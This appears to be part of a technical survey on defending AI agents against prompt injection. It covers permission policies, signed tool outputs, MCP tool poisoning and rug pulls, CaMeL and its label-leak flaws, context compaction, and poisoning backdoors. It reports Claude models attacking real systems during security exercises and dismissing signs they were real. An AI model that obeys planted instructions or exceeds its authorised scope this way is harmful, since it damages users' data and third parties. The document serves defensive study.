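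A policy lists the resources that the instruction allows, the resources that it denies, and limits such as read-only access. When the agent derives a new instruction, its software combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation. It allows only the resources that all three allow, denies any resource that at least one of them denies, and takes the strictest version of each limit. With A for the allowed list and D for the denied list:

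A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation)

D(child) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organisation)

Suppose the accountant asks the agent to compare the morning's mail with the invoices on file, and the agent derives the instruction "read the March invoices".

| Policy | Allows | Denies | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant's request | Mail, Invoices, Reports | Payroll | 100 calls an hour |
| File-reading tool | Invoices, Reports, Payroll | nothing | read only |
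| Company | Mail, Invoices, Reports, Payroll | Invoices/Audit | 50 calls an hour |
| Derived instruction | Invoices, Reports | Payroll, Invoices/Audit | read only, 50 calls an hour |

Mail drops out because the file-reading tool doesn't handle it, and Payroll drops out because the accountant's request never allowed it. The Audit subfolder sits inside an allowed folder, but a denial overrides a permission. If the stranger's email now leads the model to ask for the payroll files, the program refuses. It also refuses an order to empty the Invoices folder, because the derived instruction is read-only. (Rajagopalan and Rao count the limits as part of a permission, but their pseudocode for the enforcement program checks only the signature and the two lists. An engineer would have to add the third check.)

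An intersection never adds anything to a list and a union never removes anything, so an instruction derived from another, through any number of steps, can't permit what the original did not. But if the agent next tries to email a supplier and derives that step from "read the March invoices", the allowed list for the mail tool is empty. The agent has to derive the step from the accountant's request instead.

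Rajagopalan and Rao claim that even a hostile agent with its own signing key can't exceed its permissions, but the pseudocode doesn't fully guarantee this. The enforcement program combines the policy attached to a request with the tool's and the company's policies, but it doesn't recompute the attached policy from the parent's. An attacker who took over the agent's software could therefore attach a wider policy and sign it, and only the tool's and the company's rules would still apply. The enforcement program could prevent this by keeping its own copy of the accountant's original policy.

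Signatures alone don't prevent replay attacks, in which an attacker resends an old request, because the old signature is still valid. Rajagopalan and Rao therefore give each session a sequence number, which the agent includes in every tool call it signs. If the session is at 41, the agent signs a request containing 41. The program checks that the numbers match, runs the request, and advances the session to 42. If an attacker then resends the old request, the program rejects it because it still contains 41. If the agent sent two legitimate requests at once, both containing 41, the program would reject the second for the same reason.

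Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection with no false alarms. They tested one representative example from each of six attack categories, which they drew up themselves and describe as exhaustive, and they left the full details of the evaluation for a later version. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues examined also had excellent results on their developers' own tests. Rajagopalan and Rao have better reason for confidence where a signature or a list decides the outcome. For rephrased attacks, though, they rely on a detector, a model that scores how far an instruction has drifted from the original request, and they label its layer "advisory".

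They also say that the design doesn't verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions. If the accountant had asked the agent to delete duplicates from the Invoices folder, the original policy would have allowed deletion there, and the stranger's order to delete everything in the folder would have passed every cryptographic check.

### Forged records and genuine ones

Leong measured how often that happens, but withdrew several of the paper's original claims in the revised version of 20 October 2026. Leong had written that models recognised forged authority and then obeyed it anyway, but the score behind this claim mostly counted negated phrases. Leong had also described an attack on the combined defences whose success rate climbed to 60%, but no result file supports it. A different test of the combined defences remains in the paper, with no unauthorised deletions. Two statements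 about notifying vendors and releasing the code were untrue. The enforcement results below come from logs that Leong located and recounted, but no one else has replicated them.

In the experiment, an agent had access to a real directory of files and received records from a memory. Every genuine record carried an HMAC, a standard message authentication code. To delete anything, the agent also needed a permission token, which covered one folder. The surrounding software issued the token before calling the model and never showed it the token. Leong ran GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro through nine scenarios, 50 times each, for a total of 1,350 trials, and compared the list of files before and after each trial.

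In 750 of the trials, the record had a code made with the wrong key, had changed content, was too old, reused a one-time number, or had no code at all. The program rejected all 750 records before they reached any model.

In another 300 trials, a tool had signed text written by an attacker, so the record was valid and the model read it.

| What the signed record asked the agent to delete | Trials | Deletion attempts | Trials with a deletion |
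|---|---|---|---|
| Files, when no token existed | 150 | 123 | 0 |
| Files outside the token's folder | 36 | 31 | 0 |
| Files outside it, through a disguised path | 36 | 21 | 0 |
| Files outside it, through a link inside it | 36 | 34 | 0 |
| Files inside the token's folder | 42 | 41 | 31 |

The last 300 trials were honest requests. No file outside a token's scope disappeared in any of the 1,350.

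Most of these zeros follow from the design. To check a record, the program recomputes the code from the content and the secret key, then compares the result with the record's code. A record with the wrong code fails that comparison every time, so 750 runs show that the software works as intended but provide very little evidence about how a determined attacker would fare. Leong likewise calls the experiment a test of correctness, not an estimate of robustness. The models made the requests realistic, since the program had to parse whatever paths they produced.

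This mattered for links, which are file-system entries that look like ordinary files or folders but lead somewhere else. An earlier version of the check looked only at the text of the path and would have allowed all 34 attempts that went through a link, because each path began with the permitted folder's name. The newer check first worked out where the link led, and it refused all 34. In a separate set of attacks, Leong found that a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness test, because the program calculated a negative age and treated it as recent. Both faults were easy to fix, but they suggest that protection "by design" covers only the cases the programmer thought of.

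With the check in place, the agent still carried out the owner's approved deletions in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the failures came from a limit on the length of the model's output, and a higher limit raised the number of successes to 144. Letting the agent finish more of its work also helped the attacker, whose deletions inside the permitted folder rose from 31 of 42 to 36.

### The confused deputy

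Nobody forged anything in those 31 trials. The tool that signed the record had a genuine key, the token was valid and the files were inside its folder. Security engineers call such a tool a confused deputy, meaning a legitimate party tricked into using its authority for an attacker. The finance director who forwarded the stranger's email to the agent was also a confused deputy.

Better cryptography doesn't help here, because the attacker didn't need to forge anything. The program receives a valid code, an unexpired token and a path inside the permitted folder, exactly as it would if the owner had wanted the deletion. Any rule that uses only these facts must either allow the attacker's deletion or refuse the owner's. A detector that reads only the words has the same problem.

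Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, describe the same problem on shared scientific computing clusters. A researcher who belongs to three projects starts an agent for one of them, and the agent inherits access to all three. If hostile text in a data file takes control of the agent, it still passes every identity check because its login and file permissions are valid. Li and colleagues therefore check the agent's actions against limits drawn from its task, such as which folders it may read and how much data it may send out. These limits alone caught 75% of their attacks, and adding a detector for known attack patterns raised this to 100%.

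Narrower permissions help more than stronger signatures. If the accountant's permission covers 12 named duplicates rather than the whole folder, the stranger can at worst get the agent to delete 12 files that the accountant wanted gone. But someone has to write a permission that specific for every task.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, have a server keep its own record of what the user asked for. With each request, the agent must declare what it intends to do, to which resource, on what scale and under the influence of which outside documents. The server trusts none of this and compares it with the record. For any quantity, such as the number of files to delete, it requires that

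amount in the request ≤ amount declared ≤ amount the user's request permits.

If the record permits 12 deletions and the stranger's email leads the agent to request 300, the request fails whatever the agent declares, because declaring 300 exceeds the record and declaring 12 contradicts the request. Contradictory requests are refused, unclear ones go to a person, and a good explanation never gives the agent extra permission.

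In Zhu and Wang's tests, the server admitted none of 96 contradictory requests, but they wrote those requests to match the rules, so the result again shows that the software does what its designers specified. Producing the record, which they assume is correct, is harder. A model could write it from the accountant's words before the agent opens any mail, so that the stranger could not influence it, but the model could still misread the accountant. The record must also name the files, because a count alone would not reveal that the stranger's email had persuaded the agent to delete 12 originals instead of the 12 duplicates.

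### How a user gives an agent permission

The examples so far take place inside one company, but an agent that books a flight has to show an airline that a particular person sent it and agreed to the purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind most "sign in with" buttons. With OAuth, someone can already let a calendar service read their airline bookings without giving it their airline password.

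South and colleagues use three signed tokens. An identity provider, the service that handles the user's login, issues the first, which identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which specifies what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and contains references to the other two tokens (such as hashes of them). The airline can then check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that a specific person is behind it, and that this person granted the permission. Because the delegation token refers to a particular agent, another agent that copies it would still have to impersonate the named agent.

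Payments show why this is better than an instruction in the prompt. If a user gave the agent a card number and asked it to stay under $400, the limit would depend entirely on the model, and an attacker who swayed the model would also have the card number. South and colleagues would have the user authorise purchases at specific booking services, which store the card and enforce the spending limit. A signed payment mandate of this kind could name the seller, the maximum price and the purchase deadline. An attacker could still get the agent to buy a bad flight for $399, but not one for $4,000.

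Agents often pass work on to other agents, and each handoff is another chance for permissions to grow. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent each delegation from expanding the permissions, much as Rajagopalan and Rao's intersections do. However, a model may still choose the initial scope, and the cryptography does not correct a scope that is too wide. Withdrawing permission is also complicated when several people have authorised the same agent. VERA, one system in the survey, cuts off a shared agent only when no independent chain of authorisation to it remains.

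South and colleagues don't expect most people to write permissions in a formal language, but they consider plain language too imprecise to enforce by itself, because "sensitive data" can mean different things in different places. In their design, the user writes something like "work on the project Alpha folders but stay out of the financial ones", a model translates it into exact rules, and the user reviews the rules before they take effect. An ordinary program then enforces them.

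This relies heavily on the review. Someone who sees a list of 40 folder rules may approve it without reading, and South and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval lead people to grant it automatically. They recommend fixed rules for routine cases and asking the user only about rare or risky ones. They also recommend limiting which resources an agent can access before trying to define which tasks it may do, since folders and accounts are easier to list than tasks. This advice is practical, but it leaves much of the confused deputy problem unsolved, because an agent with access to the right folder can still do the wrong thing in it.

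### Messages that claim to come from the developer

Some messages claim an authority that no user could delegate. For example, a web page might contain a statement that the model's developer has lifted the usual limits on deleting files. The developer has more authority than the operator and the user, so the claim would matter if it were true, but the model can't verify it from the text alone.

An agent can consider how likely its developer is to send it a message during a conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in a million contains a genuine message from the developer and one in 10,000 contains a fake. Then about 1% of the messages that appear to come from the developer are genuine. Developers rarely need to send such messages, since they can change a model through training, or change the instructions and permissions that the surrounding software supplies.

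The harm from obeying a fake message depends on what it asks for. Obeying one that tells the agent to stop and check with the user wastes a few minutes, but if the agent obeys one that tells it to ignore its limits, the accountant could lose the Invoices folder. A sensible rule is therefore to give an unverified message only the authority of the channel it came through, and to let its claims make the agent more careful but never less. Zhu and Wang apply the same rule to an agent's account of its own uncertainty, which can send a request to a person but can't get it approved. Attackers can still hold up work with fake orders to stop, so these orders also need a mark where an interruption would be dangerous.

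A developer can try to teach a model such a rule. Anthropic trains its model on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from it. Anthropic also warns there that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. Like training against prompt injection, teaching a rule this way makes a fake message less likely to work, but the delete tool still needs a program in front of it. A developer that wants to lift a limit on deletions can sign the change and send it to that program, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the change is genuine.

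### Genuine instructions that are false

Even a perfect check of who gave an instruction would not have prevented a series of break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 and examined that year in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Four Claude models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In each task prompt, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and in seven runs the models attacked real systems.

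The prompts came from the people entitled to set the task, and a signature on the text would have passed verification. But the information in the prompts was false, and none of them specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers use to install software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One machine at a security company leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing all this as part of a simulation.

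The false statement only partly explains the model's behavior. Anthropic showed the outputs from that run one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it considered them closer to operational failures. It now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. A false premise from a trusted source seems to have given the model a convenient reason to dismiss contrary evidence.

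Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It noted in its reasoning that the website was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network. It then downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

Anthropic later replayed part of this run with small changes. In the original version, the model went on to interact with the company's systems in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed a business several years old lowered the rate only to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firm note in the user's turn cut it to zero. The model had already accepted that the company was real, but it lacked a clear statement of what it was allowed to attack, which the people who set the task could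 have given in one sentence.

That sentence might have stopped working during the run, though. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs involved more than a thousand actions each, so even a true and precise instruction from the right person could have lost much of its effect long before the end.

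A program that permits connections only to listed machines applies the same rule however many actions an agent takes. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The program's location also matters, because in one incident an unreleased research model reached the internet through the machines it had permission to attack. Stopping it would have required blocking those machines' outgoing traffic, since a check on the model's own connections would have let it through.

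## Is a tool's output safe to use once its source is known?

A program that limits where an agent may connect does nothing about what comes back over the connections it allows. The accountant's agent has to reach the mail server, so the company can't block that connection. It can check that the server is genuine, but that is only one of three things about a tool that somebody might authenticate:

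- the description, which is the text from which the model learns what the tool does and how to call it
- the server that runs the tool and returns its answers
- the author of whatever those answers contain.

Suppose the company's mail server signs every response. The agent's software confirms that the mail tool's description is the one the company approved, then verifies the signature with the server's public key. Both checks pass, but the response still contains the stranger's email, with its order to empty the Invoices folder, because a mail server's job includes delivering email from strangers. The signature is valid for the whole response, including that order. An agent that obeys the order is a confused deputy, even though the tool and the server are both genuine.

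*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats source authentication as only one of four conditions for a secure action. The instruction must come from an authenticated source, the agent must be pursuing a goal that the user authorised, the action must serve that goal, and no information may go where it shouldn't. A signed response can help with the first condition, provided that the signature belongs to whoever wrote the instruction.

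### How agents connect to tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. As Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains, the AI application runs a small program called a client for each server it connects to. A server may be a program on the user's own machine or a service run by another company. A typical exchange goes like this:

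1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools, and the server returns a name, a description and the expected inputs for each.
2. The application combines the lists from all its servers and gives them to the model.
3. The model requests a tool by name, with inputs, and the client passes the request to the server.
4. The server returns a result, usually text, which the application adds to the conversation.

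The descriptions therefore reach the model as text, like everything else. Luca Beurer-Kellner (2025), a researcher at the security firm Invariant Labs, built a tool that only added two numbers, but its description contained an instruction to read private files and pass along their contents with the sum. The model in Cursor, a popular coding program, followed the instruction, and the user saw only a sum and some remarks about arithmetic. In a second experiment, a tool's description changed how the model used a different, legitimate tool for sending email, so that every message went to the attacker.

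A careful user might catch such a description by reading it before approving the tool, but a server can change the description afterwards, which security engineers call a rug pull. In a demonstration by Invariant Labs, a server first offered a harmless tool for random facts. After the user had approved it, the server replaced the description with one that led the model to misdirect the user's WhatsApp messages, along with their chat history. The WhatsApp tool was genuine and nobody had tampered with it.

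### Fixing a description in place

The simplest remedy is for the client to store a hash of the description when the user approves it. The client hashes the description again whenever it fetches the list, and asks the user to review it again if the hash has changed. This would have caught the switch in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

A signature alone would not have caught the changed description, because the attacker ran the server and could have signed the new description with the same key as the original. *ETDI* (2025) therefore proposes that a tool's provider sign the description together with a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. Changing the description then requires a new version, which the client can block until the user approves it.

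| What happens | Hash stored at approval | Provider's signature alone |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters the description after approval | Caught | Caught |
| The provider changes it after approval | Caught | Missed |
| The description was hostile from the start | Missed | Missed |
| The code changes but the description doesn't | Missed | Missed |

The hash also has to cover more than the text shown in the approval dialog. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a programmer writing as jkelly-dev1 tested the current version of MCP and found that hashing only that text caught one change in eight. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description, using characters that the model receives but the screen doesn't display. A provider can sign that description, and a client can store its hash,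 without anybody noticing the hidden instructions.

Honest providers also change their tool descriptions, for example to fix a mistake or explain a new option. Each change brings another request for approval, which makes users more likely to approve without reading. A client could reduce the problem by showing only the changed words, or by asking only when the permissions change. But asking only then would miss a rug pull like Invariant Labs', which needs no new permissions because it works through a tool the user has already approved.

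MCP doesn't require any of this. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists as a threat that MCP has no built-in way to check that an approved tool is unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) includes no signature or hash for tool descriptions, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the revision of 28 July 2026, adds none. But that revision tightened the rules on logging in, which help a client and a server identify each other.

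One proposed fix would have servers publish a hash for every tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, according to *ADR-004* (2026) from MCP Hangar, whose team had already built the feature into its own software. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a separate layer of signed messages and tool definitions. In late November, no title in the Model Context Protocol index of proposals concerned signing or hashing tools.

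The Model Context Protocol lets a server label its own tools, for example as read-only or destructive, and a client can use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. Its maintainers (2026) point out that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so clients must treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. For anything that needs a guarantee, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and connections.

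### Signed tools that leak

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, measured what happens when a tool's provider is hostile. They wrote 52 tool releases that did their advertised jobs but contained hidden code to leak data. All 52 carried valid signatures from the expected publisher. They planted unique markers in private documents and counted a leak whenever a marker reached a destination that was not authorized to receive it. They then added safeguards one at a time.

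| Safeguards | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and stored publisher key | 114 |
| The above, plus labels of origin on each output | 108 |
| The above, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| The above, plus a new process for every call | 15 |
| A separate copy of the tool for each level of access | 0 |

One of their tools reads text from scanned documents using an outside service that is allowed to see invoices but not salaries. When the agent uses the tool on a salary sheet, the hidden code keeps a copy. When the agent later sends an invoice to the service, the code adds the salary sheet to the same request. The signature is valid and the destination is on the allowlist. In every trial, MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that controls where a tool may connect, blocked a transfer to an unlisted machine but let the salary sheet through.

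Starting a new process for each call erases the stored copy, but it doesn't help when a single call needs both documents, perhaps to annotate the invoice with figures from the salary sheet. Aun and colleagues' defence, the last row of the table, splits such a call between two copies of the tool. One receives only the invoice and may contact the outside service, while the other receives both documents and may reply only to the agent. The hidden code still runs, but the copy that can reach the service doesn't have the salaries and so can't leak them. A call that needs a single copy takes 10 to 49 milliseconds, and calls that need several take longer.

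Detectors did poorly against the same releases. A scan of the code flagged only one of the 52 after the researchers disguised it, and a trial run of three calls flagged 28. Since Aun and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defence, 114 out of 153 doesn't measure how common such tools are. The finding of zero leaks is more informative, because it follows from which data each copy receives and doesn't depend on recognising the attack. But it covers only leaks, and a tool can still send a harmful command to a destination it is allowed to use.

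### Proving to a third party what a website sent

When the agent's own software fetches a web page, it checks the site's certificate and knows which site answered. If another company's tool fetches the page and passes on a copy, the agent has to trust that company about where the copy came from. The tool can't prove the source by forwarding a recording of its encrypted connection, because in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, both ends share the same secret keys. As with a message authentication code, either end could therefore have produced any message in the recording, including one that appears to come from the other.

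TLSNotary, an open-source project, gets round this by bringing in a third machine, called a notary, so that the tool never holds the whole key while it matters:

1. The tool and the notary set up the connection jointly, and each ends up with a share of the key. If the key were 1011, the tool might hold 0110 and the notary 1101. Combining the shares bit by bit, with 1 wherever they differ, gives 1011, but either share alone reveals nothing about it.
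2. They encrypt the request through a joint calculation in which neither reveals its share. The website sees an ordinary visitor and doesn't have to cooperate or even know.
3. The tool receives the encrypted reply and commits to it, which means that it can't swap in a different reply later.
4. Only then does the tool learn enough to decrypt the reply. The notary signs the commitment without having read the page.

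The tool can later reveal part of the page, such as a price, and prove that it belongs to what the notary signed. The joint calculation adds seconds to a connection and can take many megabytes of traffic for a page of a few kilobytes. Some schemes reduce this overhead by having the notary relay and record the encrypted traffic, but then the proof depends on nobody tampering with the route between the notary and the website. Anyone relying on the proof also has to trust the notary, since a notary that colludes with the tool can sign a page that never existed.

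Proof of which website served a page is useful for a bank balance or a court record, where the website is also the author. It is much less useful for a page of customer reviews. If a review contained an instruction to the agent, the proof would show only that the shop's website served it. An allowlist of websites has another weakness, which is that a listed domain can expire and pass to a new owner.

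### One model to plan, another to read

If nobody can vouch for whoever wrote each email, the remaining option is to let the agent use untrusted text without letting that text determine what the agent does. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads outside text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a name such as "summary 1". The privileged model can then ask the software to show "summary 1" to the user without reading it.

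The stranger's email can no longer add a deletion to the plan, but it can still corrupt a value that the plan uses. Suppose the accountant wants to send an invoice to the address in a customer's latest email. The quarantined model has to find that address, and a line hidden in the email could make it return the stranger's address instead. The privileged model would then send the invoice there without detecting the change.

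Debenedetti and colleagues identified this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where every value came from. For the accountant's request, with a customer called Dana, the program might be:

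```
mail    = get_last_email(sender="Dana")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the email address", mail)
invoice = read_file("Invoices/March.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

The planning model writes all four lines before anyone opens the email. The interpreter then runs them in order and attaches labels as it goes:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
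| mail | outside email | the accountant |
| address | outside email, through the quarantined model | the accountant |
| invoice | company files | finance staff and listed customers |

Before the last line takes effect, the interpreter checks the company's policy, which permits an invoice to go only to an address that the accountant typed or that is on the customer list. If the quarantined model has returned Dana's usual address, the interpreter sends the email. If it has returned the stranger's, the interpreter stops and prompts the accountant. The policy doesn't depend on whether the email looked suspicious, so the interpreter also stops when Dana really has changed address, which is a drawback of low coverage.

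AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections, gives some idea of how much CaMeL reduces task completion overall. In the latest version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that agents completed 77% of its tasks with CaMeL and 84% with no defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) likewise calls the reduction comparatively modest. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, however, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks completed. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five smaller models, which completed between 26% and 53% of tasks with CaMeL. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, fell from 67% with no defence to 26%. The planning model has to write a correct program without seeing the data, which seems to be hard for weaker models. In the *AutoDojo* tests, attacks on CaMeL, including some that an automated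 search had adapted to it, succeeded at most 1.8% of the time.

### What CaMeL leaves possible

An attacker can still change the content of an authorised action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. Restricting the answers that the quarantined model can return limits the damage. If the model can only answer yes or no to whether a file is an invoice, a hostile file can at worst be counted as one, which the attacker could also have achieved by sending a real invoice.

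Wrong data can also produce a wrong action. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that contained no instructions, only false values formatted to look like part of a genuine record. These succeeded 49.1% of the time against undefended agents, 25.0% when CaMeL separated the two models but tracked no labels, and 23.1% when it also used labels and policies in the normal mode. None succeeded in the strict mode, which also labels anything that depends on an untrusted value through a condition such as "if the invoice is overdue". According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real deployments than for a benchmark.

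Tracking through conditions is harder than it sounds. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose a label, using a trick that computer scientists have known about for decades. This version leaks whether a bank balance is above 10,000:

```
rich = True
flag = True
if balance > 10000: flag = False
if flag: rich = False
if rich: send_email("stranger", "over 10,000")
```

The balance is secret, so the interpreter should block any email that depends on it. Suppose the balance is 12,000. The third line changes "flag", and the interpreter marks "flag" as secret. The program then skips the change to "rich" on the fourth line, so the interpreter never marks "rich" as secret. Because "rich" is still true and appears to be public, the email goes out. If the balance is 8,000, "rich" becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the stranger learns whether the balance is above or below 10,000.

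They also found that the interpreter sits inside a loop that retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on the secret, so each attempt can leak one yes-or-no answer, and twenty answers are enough to identify any whole number up to about a million. These are flaws in the guarantee more than ready-made attacks, because the planning model, which never reads the stranger's text, would have to write a program with the right structure. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that labels aren't lost in this way. It resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

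A malicious tool can defeat CaMeL's labels even if the interpreter has no flaws. CaMeL labels a tool's reply based largely on which tool sent it and what the agent gave that tool in the same call. Aun and colleagues wrote a tool that stored a private email from one call and returned its text in a later call that involved only public data. CaMeL labelled the reply public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient, even in strict mode. The attack works only if the company has listed the tool as having no side effects, but a company might well do that for a signed tool from a known publisher.

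CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so if the user pastes in a stranger's text, that text reaches the planning model directly. And somebody has to write and update the policies, a burden that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge.

### Do labels survive a summary?

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once. When the conversation nears the limit, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The summary mixes the user's words with whatever the agent has read, so the labels on the original passages no longer match any separate piece of text.

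Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied this in two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded, the software inserted the summary as though the user had written it.

This matters for a defence such as Progent, which has a model read the user's latest request and write a list of permitted actions. In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an order to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because a question about spending doesn't call for one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and permits a payment to the attacker's account. When a small model wrote the summaries, 31 of 100 attacks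 succeeded under Progent after compaction, compared with 33 with no defence.

(Progent's developers have it write the list once per session, which would avoid this. But in Fei and colleagues' tests the agent then completed only 12% of users' second tasks, compared with 68% when Progent wrote a new list for each request.)

Better models help against planted instructions. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that mentioned it. They did much worse in another test, where the attacker planted plain data. The user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice, which listed the attacker's account but contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while permissions derived from the user's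 own words never did.

Fei and colleagues prove that no improvement in the summaries can fully solve this. Let g be the probability that a system acts on the account number in a genuine notice, and f the probability that it acts on the one in a forged notice. If the system has only the text to go on, then

g − f ≤ d,

where d measures how far apart genuine and forged notices are as text, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If d is 0.1 and the system honours 95% of genuine notices, it must also honour at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the genuine format perfectly, d is 0 and the system treats both alike, just as a classifier does with perfectly copied office notices.

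Their remedy is to give the agent and the permission system different texts. The software attaches a message authentication code and a number to each of the user's messages as it arrives. At compaction, it copies those messages word for word and authenticates the complete list in order. The agent still reads the summary, but the permission system receives only the user's messages, and it permits nothing if a code is wrong or a message is missing. Without the completeness check, an attacker might remove a later message such as "cancel that payment".

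In 40 attacked sessions, seven of the attacker's actions succeeded without this check and none with it, as long as the agent read the summary. The agent also completed 13 of the user's tasks with the check, compared with 9 without it. Eight attacks designed to defeat the check failed to get any of the attacker's text past it. The check takes less than half a millisecond per request.

CaMeL resisted attacks fairly well without such a check because its policies depend on where each value came from, not on what the latest request appears to permit. Even so, 3 of 36 attacks on banking tasks succeeded after compaction. A stricter system can give a summary the combined labels of everything that went into it, as Garby and colleagues' design does for a whole conversation. This preserves every label, but a single untrusted email makes the whole summary untrusted, including the part that repeats the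 user's request. To avoid this, programmers have to send untrusted text to a separate conversation from the start.

Memory can make the problem last beyond one session. Many agents save notes to a file and load them in the next session, sometimes as if the user had written them. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI changed the Codex reviewer, which checks risky actions against what the user authorised, so that it no longer treats summaries as the user's words. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle. It worked within one running program, but it accepted old messages that an attacker had copied into a file the agent could write to. Their own check rejected those messages because the software kept its keys and message count out of the agent's reach.

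A perfect record of the user's words doesn't help when the user leaves the decision to a document, as in "pay the rent to the account in the notice". Fei and colleagues conclude that the system must then authenticate the document's source, and they suggest signed tool outputs as one way to do this. The landlord would have to sign the notice, because a mail server would also sign a forged one.

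## Can provenance keep poisoned data out of training?

The landlord's signature would help an agent that reads the notice while it works, but it does nothing about text the agent's model was trained on months earlier. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web (pretraining), and then on smaller sets of examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning). Contractors write some of those examples, and other models write some of the rest.

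In data poisoning, an attacker slips material into a model's training data to make the model do something the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they don't include the trigger.

A developer can run a detector over the data or require provenance, a record of where each item came from and what people have done to it since.

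### How few documents it takes

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the larger models trained on far more text, and they also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document was the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens.

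Inserting 100 poisoned documents didn't create the backdoor, but inserting 250 did at every model size. The backdoored models wrote normally until they met the trigger, then produced gibberish. For the largest model, the 250 documents supplied about one training token in 620,000. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. Whether this worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

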